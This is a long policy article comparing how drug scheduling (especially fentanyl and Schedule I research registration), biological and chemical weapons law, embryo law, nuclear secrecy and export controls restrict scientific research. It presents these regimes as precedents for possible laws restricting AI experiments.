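# When research itself is illegal: drug, weapons and export law as precedents for restricting AI experiments

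## What does it mean for research to be illegal?

Governments restrict some scientific research by law, and a researcher who breaks these laws can go to prison even if the work had a good aim. The best-developed restrictions cover illegal drugs, biological and chemical weapons, human embryos, nuclear weapons design, and exports of technology with military uses. In 2025 and 2026 legislators drafted bills that would also restrict certain artificial intelligence (AI) experiments, so the older laws are worth studying as precedents.

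Drug law offers a simple example. Suppose a chemist wants to find a better antidote to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid behind many overdose deaths in the United States. One way is to make close chemical relatives of fentanyl and test what each one does. Testing is necessary because drugs with similar structures can have different effects. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* gives the example of naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses. Naloxone resembles morphine chemically but blocks the receptors that other opioids act on.

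The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) places "any quantity" of a fentanyl-related substance in Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs in US law. The Act defines these substances by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. A compound that fits the definition is illegal even if no official list names it and nobody has ever made it. So a chemist who makes one milligram without a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) commits a federal crime. A registered researcher may make small quantities, but only after telling the government what the work involves and how much of the substance it needs. By the DEA's count, 38 researchers held a registration for these substances in July 2025.

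Congress made the ban this broad because traffickers kept altering the fentanyl molecule to stay ahead of the law. But at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing in January 2020, published as *Fentanyl Analogues* (2021), the subcommittee's chair, Karen Bass, warned that banning the whole class could hold back work on antidotes and addiction treatments.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

The chemist's molecules, and the knowledge of how to make them, are useful to both traffickers and doctors. Research is dual-use when its results, materials or methods can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Biosecurity specialists use the term in roughly this way. Husbands (2014), in *Responsibilities or Requirements*, describes such research as work that scientists do for beneficial purposes but that others could misuse to cause deliberate harm.

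Export officials mean something else. For them the line runs between civilian and military uses, and a dual-use item is one that has both. Charatsis (2016), in *Interferences between non-proliferation and science*, found no common definition at European or international level, so officials rely on lists. The European Union's list runs from metal alloys and machine tools to optical sensors and satellite navigation. A machine tool can be on it without anyone thinking that research on machine tools is sinister. Conversely, a study of how a virus escapes a vaccine is dual-use to a biosecurity official even if no army wants the result. (Defence planners have a third, approving sense. When EU experts said that about 30% of one large EU research programme had a dual-use focus, they meant that civilian and defence industry could share the benefits, and many of the technologies may not have needed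 an export licence at all.)

The biosecurity sense of "dual use" became more common after 2004, when a US National Research Council committee published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Earlier policy had tried to stop the spread of materials and technologies. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, says the committee's report shifted concern to research itself. "Dual use research of concern" then became the official US label for the riskiest biological research, until the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the policies built on it.

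Neither meaning would work on its own as the definition of a crime. Charatsis remarks that almost any field of science could be misused, just as almost any object can be a murder weapon. Charatsis proposes defining dual-use research by reference to the items that export law already restricts. This makes the term usable but rather circular, since whoever writes the list decides what counts. Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by basing the restriction on some narrower fact.

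### Six legal triggers

That narrower fact is the legal trigger, the thing that brings a piece of research under a restriction. There are six common ones.

- Purpose. Under the biological weapons chapter of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison. Growing the same agent for a vaccine is no offence under that provision.
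- Material. It is a crime in the United States to possess variola virus, the cause of smallpox, without the authority of the health secretary.
- Experiment. The United Kingdom's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 allows licensed research on human embryos but forbids anyone to keep an embryo growing in the laboratory past 14 days.
- Information. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, a nuclear weapon design is Restricted Data, secret from its creation even if its creator has never worked for the government.
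- Recipient. An engineer who shows controlled technical drawings to a foreign colleague in the next office may need an export licence, because US law treats this as a "deemed export".
- Money. US policy since July 2026 bars federal agencies from paying for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways.

One project can meet several triggers. A foreign doctoral student who studies Ebola virus at a US university on a federal grant has to consider rules on the material, the recipient and the funding. A single statute can also combine triggers. Under the U.S. Code, possessing a select agent (a pathogen or toxin on a federal list) without registration carries up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years for certain "restricted persons" who possess one at all, including people under indictment for a serious crime,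 unlawful users of controlled drugs and people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

### Four strengths of restriction

A rule applies when its trigger is met. What the researcher can do next depends on which of four levels of strength the rule has.

An outright crime cannot be done lawfully, so nobody can apply for permission to build a biological weapon. A licence is official permission, given in advance, to do what is otherwise forbidden. US drug law calls it registration. The distinction is not always sharp. Smallpox research carries a minimum sentence of 25 years unless the health secretary authorises it, and two official repositories in the world keep the virus for research. For nearly every laboratory, smallpox research is in practice an outright crime.

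A duty of secrecy restricts what researchers may pass on. The main offences concerning Restricted Data involve communicating it, so the law treats a physicist who works out a weapon design alone differently from one who emails it to a friend.

A funding condition has the least legal force of the four. It binds only those who take public money, and the government enforces it by withdrawing that money. Suppose three laboratories each want to make a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, work that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

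The first laboratory has a federal grant for the project. It may not do the work, and if an experiment accidentally falls within the prohibition, the lead scientist must stop it and notify the funder within 24 hours. A private foundation funds the second, a laboratory at a university that holds federal life sciences grants for other work. The university must identify the project and report it to its main federal funder every year. The U.S. Government "strongly" encourages the university to have procedures for stopping such work, but the prohibition covers only federally funded research. The third laboratory belongs to a company that takes no federal money. The government encourages the company to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may count against it if it ever applies for federal funds.

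This policy does not make the experiment illegal for the second or third laboratory. According to its first footnote, stopping all such research by US entities would require further legislation. The private laboratories must still obey every other law, including export controls and, if the virus is a select agent, the requirement to register.

A grant-holder who violates the funding condition can lose eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as the whole institution's. New grant terms will also require recipients to confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses from fraud. A scientist who does the experiment and certifies otherwise therefore breaks the law by lying, even though the experiment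 itself is not a crime.

### Purpose, knowledge and strict liability

These laws apply "regardless of purpose" in the sense that a good motive, such as wanting to cure a disease, is rarely a defence to a charge of unlicensed possession. But most of the serious offences still require proof of the accused person's state of mind, usually that they knew what they were doing. A microbiologist who keeps an unregistered vial of Ebola virus in the hope of making a vaccine commits the select agent offence, but one who honestly believes the vial holds a harmless strain does not, because the prosecutor has to prove *knowing* possession.

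A ban can be based on purpose, where the prosecutor must show what the material was for, or on possession, where having it is enough. US biological weapons law began with a purpose-based ban and has moved towards a possession-based one. The original 1990 Act punished people who held an agent "for use as a weapon", and its definition of that phrase excluded work for protective or other peaceful purposes. Congress added a note that it did not intend to restrain peaceful science.

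Between 2001 and 2004, Congress steadily reduced what prosecutors must prove about a scientist's purpose in possessing a dangerous biological agent. In October 2001, weeks after the first anthrax letters, it reversed the definition of "for use as a weapon" so that the phrase now covers holding an agent for anything other than a peaceful purpose. It also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Purpose still matters for that offence, but the jury compares it with what the researcher actually holds, so an honest researcher with far more toxin than any experiment could use could be convicted. In 2002 Congress made unregistered possession of select agents a crime regardless of purpose, and in 2004 it did the same for smallpox.

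Fentanyl chemistry shows the same difference with a single molecule. If a new relative of fentanyl is not on any schedule, prosecutors can rely on an older rule for drug "analogues", which covers a substance only if someone intends it for human consumption, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses* explains. That rule does not cover a chemist who makes the substance only for tests in glassware. Once the whole class is in Schedule I, the chemist needs a registration whatever the tests are for. UCLA's *The HALT Fentanyl Act and Impact on Research* warns the university's scientists that unregistered possession is illegal even for samples they made before the law took effect.

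At the 2020 hearing, Kevin Butler, a federal public defender, objected that a class-wide ban would let prosecutors seek long mandatory sentences without proving that a substance harms people or that anyone meant it to. The case for banning possession is that some materials are dangerous no matter who holds them. Smallpox can leak or be stolen even from a well-meaning scientist. That argument seems very strong for smallpox and much weaker for a milligram of an untested compound that might be an antidote.

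The possession offences described above all require knowledge, so they do not impose strict liability, which is liability without proof of a guilty state of mind. The select agent rules come closest to it in the offence of transferring an agent to someone unregistered. "Reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient is unregistered is enough, so a careless sender can be guilty. Strict liability is more common where prison is not at stake. US export officials can fine a company or university that did not know it was breaking the rules, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful. The 2026 life sciences policy is somewhat similar, since a scientist may lose funding for failing to recognise that an experiment had become dangerous gain-of-function research.

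The main regimes differ in their ways out as much as in their penalties:

| Regime | Trigger | Strength | Maximum penalty | How a researcher gets permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, Schedule I | Material | Licence | 20 years for making a small amount; life for large amounts of some drugs | Register with the DEA |
| US export control | Recipient | Licence | 20 years | Apply for an export licence; most openly publishable research needs none |
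| US biological weapons law | Purpose | Outright crime | Life | None for weapons; peaceful work is outside the ban |
| US select agent rules | Material, and who holds it | Licence | 5 years if unregistered; 10 for restricted persons | Register with the federal programme; restricted persons cannot |
| US smallpox law | Material | Outright crime, with a narrow exception | Life | Work under the health secretary's authority |
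| US chemical weapons law | Purpose | Outright crime | Any term of years; death if someone dies | None for weapons; peaceful types and quantities are outside the ban |
| UK embryo law | Experiment | Licence to day 14, then outright crime | 2 years if unlicensed; 10 past the limit | Licence from the fertility regulator; none past day 14 |
| US nuclear secrecy | Information | Duty of secrecy | Life, if the aim is to harm the US or help another state | Security clearance, or declassification |
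| US life sciences policy, 2026 | Money | Funding condition | Loss of grants; 5 years' ineligibility | None for dangerous work; independent review for borderline work |

Maximum penalties are a poor guide to how these laws are usually enforced. *Blurred lines* (Anand, 2025), a comparison of national rules on dual-use biology, reports that US enforcement combines funding restrictions, administrative penalties and criminal liability. European authorities mostly enforce their rules by refusing export licences and imposing fines, and rarely impose criminal sanctions.

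## How do drug laws control research on banned substances?

Most countries' drug laws implement two United Nations treaties, both of which allow scientific use of the drugs they control. The older one, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, requires governments to limit the production, trade, possession and use of drugs such as heroin, cocaine and cannabis to medical and scientific purposes. Earlier agreements had left the growing of opium poppies, coca and cannabis largely uncontrolled, according to the United Nations' history of the treaty, *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*.

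The treaty has a stricter rule for the drugs it treats as most dangerous. Under Article 2(5), a government that thinks a ban is the best way to protect public health must prohibit such a drug "except for amounts which may be necessary for medical and scientific research only" (text from AustLII, a legal database). Even the strictest rule in the treaty therefore allows research. Cannabis was on the list of these drugs until 2020, when the UN's drug commission removed it.

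The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers LSD, psilocybin and other drugs that the older treaty did not. Article 7 requires governments to prohibit all use of the most restricted substances except for scientific and "very limited" medical purposes. Only authorised people may do this work, in institutions that the government runs or has specifically approved. The government must also license possession, limit each researcher's supply to what the authorised purpose requires, and make researchers keep records. Negotiators dropped a stricter draft that would have required advance notice of every animal or laboratory study and prior approval for any other research project.

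The preamble to the *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (Centre for International Law, 1971) calls medical and scientific use of these substances "indispensable" and says that their availability for such use should not be "unduly restricted". Scientists can quote this principle, but the treaty sets no deadline for answering an application and does not oblige a government to approve any particular study.

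### Getting a Schedule I registration

US law requires more than the treaties do. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, a scientist who wants to study a Schedule I drug must convince the federal health department that the research is worth doing and the DEA that the drug will not be diverted to illegal use.

A pharmacologist who wants to study how psilocybin affects memory in mice must submit an application that includes a research protocol, a CV and a list of publications. The protocol must state the study's purpose, the amount of psilocybin needed, the number and species of animals, the doses, the location and the security arrangements.

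DEA regulations give the agency seven days to send the application to the health department, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it. The department then has 21 days to judge the applicant's competence and the merits of the protocol, or 30 days if the study is a clinical trial. If it approves, the DEA has ten days to issue the registration or begin proceedings to refuse it, on grounds such as a drug conviction, a false statement on the form or the loss of a state licence. These limits add up to 38 days for the mouse study, but the health department's 21 days start only once the protocol is complete. Many scientists say that delays deter them from studying these drugs at all.

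A trial in humans also needs an ethics board's approval and the FDA's permission to test an unapproved medicine, which researchers request through an "investigational new drug" application. Many states also require their own permit.

Registration brings continuing duties. The psilocybin has to stay in a securely locked, solidly built cabinet. The pharmacologist may buy it only from a registered supplier, using a special order form, and must ask the DEA before exceeding the quantity in the protocol. The laboratory has to record what it receives and uses, keep the records for two years and count its stock at least every two years. It needs a waiver to give anyone with a drug felony conviction access to the drug. DEA investigators can inspect the premises, and the registration must be renewed every year.

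The health department's review is unusual. There is a reasonable case for it, since a police agency is badly placed to tell a serious experiment from a pretext for obtaining drugs. But studies with federal grants have already been through scientific review, and clinical trials through the FDA. The Act also doesn't require this review for Schedule II drugs, which include cocaine and methamphetamine, and it is hard to see why a study of psilocybin in mice needs more scientific vetting than a study of methamphetamine in mice.

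In the United Kingdom, a university that wants to hold a Schedule 1 drug (the British list is separate but similar) applies to the Home Office, the interior ministry, for a licence covering a particular site. Officials check whether the people responsible have criminal records, review storage and record-keeping, and may visit. They want to know that the need for the drug is genuine, but the law does not require the health department to rule on the protocol's merit. Ethics boards and the medicines regulator review clinical trials separately. A university research laboratory generally needs no Home Office licence to possess drugs in the less restricted Schedule 2, so moving a drug from Schedule 1 to Schedule 2 makes a big practical difference to British scientists.

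Drug law can affect chemists elsewhere in Europe before they have made anything. *Nemo Censetur Ignorare Legem* (Bianchi, Campalani and colleagues, 2025), a legal guide for research chemists, describes end-user declarations as standard practice for buying many ordinary reagents. Licensing times and penalties still differ between EU member states.

### How does the law decide which molecules are banned?

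A researcher needs a registration only if the law covers the molecule. US law uses three methods to decide which molecules are covered, and the recent history of fentanyl shows why Congress kept adding methods.

The oldest method is to list banned drugs by name, which gives chemists the most certainty because a compound is either on the list or not. Normally the DEA must obtain a scientific evaluation from the health department before it adds a drug, although in an emergency it can list one temporarily for up to three years. The weakness of this method is that chemists can alter a drug faster than the DEA can list the new versions. For example, a competent chemist can replace fentanyl's propionyl group, a small cluster of atoms at one end of the molecule, with something similar. The DEA temporarily banned acetylfentanyl in July 2015, butyryl fentanyl in May 2016 and furanyl fentanyl in November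 2016, all of which differ from fentanyl only in that group.

Congress had tried to solve this problem in 1986 with the analogue rule. An analogue is a substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug. It must also have a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the accused must have claimed or intended that it would. If an analogue is meant for human consumption, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug. The rule can therefore apply to a new molecule from the day someone invents it.

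The drawback is that nobody can be sure in advance what "substantially similar" means. Chemists have no agreed measure of similarity, so juries end up choosing between expert witnesses. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the rule too vague to apply to the drug alphaethyltryptamine, after chemists disagreed about whether its structure resembled that of two listed drugs. Other courts have mostly upheld the rule.

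The Supreme Court reduced the risk to people who do not know what they are handling. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), McFadden had supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", synthetic stimulants labelled as not for human consumption. The Court held that prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the substance was illegal under the drug laws, even without knowing what it was, or that the defendant knew which substance it was, including the features that make it an analogue, even without knowing that the law covered it.

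The second route does little to protect research chemists, because they generally know the structure of what they make. The analogue rule's limit to human consumption does protect them, since it leaves out animal studies and test-tube work. The rule also exempts human trials that the FDA has allowed to proceed. Although it is vague, it interferes with very little legitimate research.

The third method defines a class of substances by their chemistry. The DEA used it for fentanyl-related substances in a temporary order in February 2018, and Congress made the control permanent in 2025. The statute covers compounds that differ from fentanyl by any of five changes: replacing either of two rings at the ends with another single ring, attaching various small groups at either of two places in the middle, or replacing the propionyl group. The class excludes any compound the government has listed separately.

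The class is very large because the five changes can be combined. If each change had only ten options, plus the option of leaving that part alone, there would be 11⁵ − 1 = 161,050 banned compounds, excluding the unchanged molecule. The real number is far larger, since the statute covers "any monocycle" (any single ring), with or without further additions.

A chemist can check a drawing of a molecule against this definition before starting work, which makes it much more predictable than "substantially similar". But the definition covers compounds regardless of their effects, including inactive ones and possible antidotes. The Act has no special procedure for removing controls on a compound that proves harmless. Fentanyl is in Schedule II because doctors use it as an anaesthetic, so a laboratory can face a lighter application process for fentanyl, which is killing people, than for an untested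 relative.

Britain had added a similar definition of fentanyl's relatives to its drug law by the late 1980s. In 2016 it also took a different approach with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which covers almost any substance that affects the mind except alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. The Act would have restricted a great deal of neuroscience research, so Parliament exempted research approved by an ethics review body.

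### The only legal cannabis farm

Registered researchers also need a lawful source of the drug. In 1968 the US government contracted with the University of Mississippi to grow cannabis for research, and until 2021 that was the only lawful domestic source. Private manufacturers could register to make other Schedule I drugs for researchers, but researchers who wanted cannabis had to get it through the National Institute on Drug Abuse, the federal agency that later ran the contract.

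This gave the agency a say over which questions scientists could study. Donald Abrams, a doctor in San Francisco, wanted to test whether cannabis could help AIDS patients who were losing weight, but in 1995 the agency refused to supply it. He got the cannabis, and federal funding, in 1997, after redesigning the study to test whether the drug was safe for people with HIV. From 1999 to 2015, privately funded researchers also had to pass a Public Health Service review, on top of the FDA's and the DEA's, before they could get cannabis from the agency.

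The arrangement also obstructed drug development. The FDA expects the final trials of a medicine to use the product the company intends to sell. The Mississippi farm grew cannabis for research and not for sale, so a company that wanted to turn the plant into an approved medicine had no domestic supplier for a product it could sell.

Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to start a second farm. In 2007 a DEA administrative law judge recommended granting the application, after finding that the existing supply was inadequate. The agency's leadership rejected the recommendation in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013. In 2016 the DEA changed its policy and invited new growers to apply, but registered none for almost five years.

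The DEA had long argued that the Single Convention prevented it from registering more growers. The treaty requires a government agency to license cannabis growers and buy their crops, but it does not limit a country to one farm. A Justice Department summary of the treaty's duties, published in 2026 and attached to Smart Approaches to Marijuana's *Petition for Review* (2026), refers to "growers" in the plural. In a 2018 opinion, the department's lawyers concluded that the DEA itself had to buy the crops, and a rule of December 2020 set up a system for doing so. The DEA registered the first new growers in 2021, twenty years after Craker applied.

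The treaty restricted supply, but the United States chose to rely on a single supplier for half a century. A licence to study a substance is of little use to researchers who can't get it. The same would be true of a licence to experiment on dangerous AI models that only a few companies possess.

### A faster route that researchers struggle to use

The HALT Fentanyl Act, which created the permanent class ban in July 2025, also relaxed the rules for Schedule I research in general. Under its main reform, a scientist already registered for Schedule I or II research can start a study 30 days after telling the government which substance it will use, how much it needs and what makes it eligible. BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026) confirms that the scientist needs no further approval from the DEA. If the scientist has no such registration, the DEA must treat the notice as a full application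 and, within 45 days, either grant it or begin proceedings to refuse it.

This faster route is open only to studies of a drug under an FDA investigational application and to studies that the health, defence or veterans' department conducts or funds. These bodies normally do their own scientific review, which is presumably why Congress was willing to skip a second one. A chemist funded only by a charity, a company or the National Science Foundation still has to take the older route unless the drug has an FDA application.

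Several smaller changes apply more widely. Colleagues at the same institution can work under one scientist's registration if that scientist names them and accepts responsibility for what they do. One registration can now cover several sites if the same institution controls them and they are in the same city or county. Previously the DEA required a separate registration for each place of work, even within a single study (Ropes & Gray, *HALT Fentanyl Act*, 2025). Adding another drug from the same schedule no longer automatically requires a new inspection.

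The Act also deals with drugs that become illegal during an experiment. A scientist who already has a Schedule I registration may continue, but must apply within 90 days to cover the new substance. A scientist without one has to stop. This seems rather harsh on a small laboratory that had no reason to register until the government changed the list.

Congress gave the Attorney General six months, until January 2026, to issue rules putting this into practice. Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), which campaigns for looser drug laws, reported in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act Scientists Are Still Waiting* that the guidance was still missing a year after the Act passed. In SSDP's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines*, an unnamed researcher with a Schedule II licence describes sending the new notice and an ordinary application at the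 same time. The researcher says that the notice was never answered and that local DEA officers seemed largely unfamiliar with the law.

That account comes from a group with a position to defend, but it points to a real difficulty. The Act took effect immediately, whether or not the rules were ready, so a researcher who gave valid notice should have been able to start after 30 days even if the DEA did not reply. In practice, a university's lawyers may not want to rely on the DEA's silence, because the research would be a federal crime if they were wrong. A supplier may be just as cautious. Under the Act, a copy of the researcher's application is enough proof for the supplier when a drug is newly banned, but there is no matching provision for the 30-day notice.

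### Cannabis and psychedelics in late 2026

The other way to make research easier is to move the drug out of Schedule I. In April 2026 the Acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, moved FDA-approved cannabis medicines and cannabis sold under a state medical licence to Schedule III, which has lighter controls. The Justice Department (2026) presented the order as a boost for medical research.

The federal order rescheduling marijuana changes little for most laboratories. Bulk cannabis outside the state medical systems remains in Schedule I, as do unapproved extracts and synthetic versions of THC, cannabis's main intoxicating ingredient. *Federal marijuana rescheduling arrives*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, concludes that the order maintains the status quo for research sponsors.

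A researcher with a DEA registration for cannabis may now study products from a state-licensed business, if that business also held a federal registration when it supplied them. This could help scientists who want to test what patients actually buy. But Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026) reports that the 900 businesses the DEA had approved by 30 October were all in seven states with medical programmes only. The agency had also moved to reject applicants in California, Illinois, Oregon and other places that allow recreational sales, so dispensaries there may still be unable to supply researchers lawfully. On 25 November a federal appeals court paused part of the DEA's guidance on whom these businesses may trade with, but National Law Review's *Where You Stand Depends on Where You Sit* notes that the pause does not give anyone a registration.

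The treaty's purchase requirement, which the DEA once cited against a second research farm, is now largely a matter of paperwork. Under the order, published in the Federal Register (2026), a state-licensed grower sets a nominal price for its crop, sells the crop to the DEA at that price, and immediately buys it back for the same amount plus a fee.

A proposal to move all cannabis to Schedule III would matter much more to scientists, because it would cover the raw plant. The DEA finished its hearing on the proposal on 15 July (Caceres and Steel, 2026, *Loper Bright Unlikely To Upend DEA Rescheduling Challenges*). By early November, the two sides had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's recommendation (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). An appeals court declined in September to suspend the April order, but in late November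 opponents were still asking the court to overturn it (Reisman, 2026, *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*).

Federal officials have promoted research on psychedelics, but the drugs remain in Schedule I. President Trump signed an executive order in April 2026 to speed up research on them and their approval as medicines. By October the FDA had received 433 applications to test psychedelics in people, about 40% of them active, according to National Law Review's *Psychedelics Move Toward the Mainstream*. In November the health department announced up to $4.9 million to prepare for trials of ibogaine, a plant-derived psychedelic that can cause fatal heart rhythms. High Times' *‘Ibogaine. Remember the Name’* notes that ibogaine is still a Schedule I drug. The FDA held a public hearing on psychedelic treatments in September, but a week later the DEA moved to ban several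 more psychedelics, according to *DEA Moves To Ban Several Psychedelics* (Gorsline, 2026).

A drug is most likely to leave Schedule I through FDA approval of a medicine. The leading candidate is COMP360, a psilocybin treatment for depression from Compass Pathways. Approval would establish an accepted medical use, and a 2015 statute would then give the DEA 90 days to reschedule. But the DEA might move only the company's product and keep psilocybin itself in Schedule I. Johnson and Arora, in *Beware the Bifurcated Schedule for Psychedelics*, cite the precedent of Marinol, a capsule of synthetic THC. The DEA put Marinol in Schedule II in 1986 but kept cannabis and unapproved forms of THC in Schedule I.

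Arora and Johnson, who has studied psychedelics for more than two decades, oppose such a split unless the product is shown to be safer or harder to abuse than the molecule in other forms. The split would be awkward for researchers, because a laboratory could study the company's capsules under the lighter rules but would need a Schedule I registration to study the same molecule from any other source.

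## When does sharing research count as an illegal export?

Export controls restrict who may receive goods and knowledge, whereas drug laws restrict who may hold a substance. A researcher can therefore break export controls by sending an email or training a visitor. Governments use these controls mainly to slow the development of rival militaries and to stop other states from building nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

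The controls cover physical items, software and "technology". The software has included encryption programs, which led to court cases in the 1990s. A short-lived US rule of 2025 would have added the model weights of the most powerful AI systems to the controls. *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers* (Scott, Peel and colleagues, 2020) defines technology as the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. That information can take the form of a blueprint, a lecture or even a conversation.

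Norway's foreign ministry explains why information is controlled in its guide for exporters, *Veileder for eksport av teknologi* (Utenriksdepartementet, 2025). Someone who learns how to make a controlled machine can build as many as they like, and nobody can take the knowledge back, whereas someone who only gets hold of the machine may manage to copy parts of it.

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department, cover items on the US Munitions List and related technical data. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department, cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The European Union controls dual-use items through Regulation 2021/821, but each member state issues its own licences and makes its own rules for weapons.

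These lists look alike because governments negotiate them together. The broadest agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 members. It succeeded COCOM, a Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries. Other groups of governments agree on lists for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological items. These lists bind researchers only once a government puts them into national law.

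The Wassenaar system is getting weaker. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, Russia often blocks agreement among the members, and China has never joined. Some governments have responded by adding their own controls. In November 2024, for example, Norway introduced a national list covering technology for making advanced chips and quantum computers.

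### What does a US university have to check?

Suppose a metallurgist at a US university studies strong aluminium alloys and wants to take on an Iranian doctoral student. The university's export control officer has to answer five questions.

*Is the technology listed?* Aluminium alloys are on the dual-use lists because some centrifuges for enriching uranium need light, very strong tubes. The nuclear entry covers alloys that can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals, in tubes or cylinders more than 75 millimetres across. The control on information covers only "required" know-how, meaning the part that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the listed performance. A new heat treatment that takes an alloy past the threshold could qualify, but a textbook explanation of why metals harden doesn't. A treatment that qualifies stays controlled even when a laboratory uses it for bicycle frames.

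"Use" is also defined more narrowly than in everyday language. The standard definition lists operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Utenriksdepartementet reads the "and" literally, so all six have to be involved. Someone who only operates a listed instrument therefore doesn't normally receive controlled "use" technology.

Under the EAR, whether sharing research requires a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the purpose. The metallurgist could probably discuss the heat treatment with a British colleague without a licence, but almost certainly not with the Iranian student. The ITAR are stricter and require a licence for nearly all foreigners, with a few exemptions. The university must also check the government's lists of restricted organisations. Scott and colleagues describe how the University of Massachusetts Lowell sent technology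 that was not on a control list to a Pakistani organisation that was on a list of restricted organisations.

If the Iranian student learns the heat treatment in Massachusetts, US law treats this as an export to Iran, known as a "deemed export". US permanent residents and refugees are exempt. For everyone else, nationality under the EAR is based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, whereas under the ITAR it includes every citizenship the person has ever held. An engineer who was born a Chinese citizen and became Canadian is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR.

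Norway has a deemed export rule too, although it counts anyone with a Norwegian passport as Norwegian. The EU regulation has no general equivalent. It covers technology sent out of the EU, including by email. It requires a licence for help given to a foreign visitor inside the EU only in special cases, such as a link to weapons of mass destruction.

Export controls do not cover information that anyone can obtain, or ordinary teaching from a university's course catalogue. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction for trying to send defence data to China. The jury could convict only if the government proved that the documents were not in the public domain. The EAR also do not cover manuscripts that a researcher sends to foreign editors or reviewers in the hope of publishing them.

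*Does the fundamental research exclusion apply?* This question usually matters most to a university, because the answer can make the other four unnecessary.

### The fundamental research exclusion

In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from American universities, and they pressed scientists to withdraw papers from conferences. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the lost technology and that openness helped the United States stay ahead.

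President Reagan largely adopted this view in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, which made it US policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required secrecy, the government was supposed to classify the work. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguished this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production.

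The directive did not override export statutes, so researchers rely on the definitions in the EAR and the ITAR. The current EAR definition adds mathematics and explicitly requires that the researchers have not accepted restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons.

The exclusion therefore depends on whether the research is open, and not on whether it is harmless or far from practical use. If the metallurgist intends to publish everything and has promised nobody otherwise, the Iranian student can share in the project's results without an export licence, even if a centrifuge designer would love to read them. (US sanctions on Iran are a separate problem.)

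A university can lose the exclusion without noticing, most commonly by signing a contract that lets a sponsor veto publication. A short review is fine if the sponsor only wants to remove its own trade secrets or file a patent. A university can also lose the exclusion by accepting limits on who may do the work, such as a clause requiring the sponsor to approve each foreign researcher. Under the ITAR, specific government controls on access or dissemination end the exclusion for federally funded work. A professor who privately promises a company to keep something confidential can also put the exclusion at risk, even if the university's contract doesn't require confidentiality.

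The exclusion has limits even when nobody signs anything. It covers the results of the research, but not controlled information used to produce them. If a company shares its confidential alloy recipe with the laboratory, showing it to the Iranian student may require a licence. The exclusion also doesn't cover physical goods, so sending a sample abroad is an ordinary export. The ITAR version covers only research at accredited universities in the United States.

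Under both sets of US rules, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. For an unwitting violation, the maximum civil fine in 2025 was about $375,000 under the EAR and $1.3 million under most of the ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. The government can also bar a university from exporting. EU member states set their own penalties, which the EU requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

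### Europe's test depends on the aim of the research

The EU exempts "basic scientific research", meaning experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not primarily aimed at a specific practical goal.

The American and European tests can give opposite answers. An open project to make a better alloy for aircraft wings is fundamental research in the United States, because the American definition includes applied work. It probably falls outside the EU exemption because it has a practical aim. A physicist who works purely out of curiosity but accepts a secrecy clause loses the American exclusion but may keep the European exemption.

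The American test is easier to apply because an export control officer can read the contract, whereas deciding whether research is basic is much harder. Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* cites a study in which 49 scientists and policymakers gave conflicting accounts of what basic research is. When someone walks into a laboratory, one of them asked, "how do you know whether they are doing basic or applied research?"

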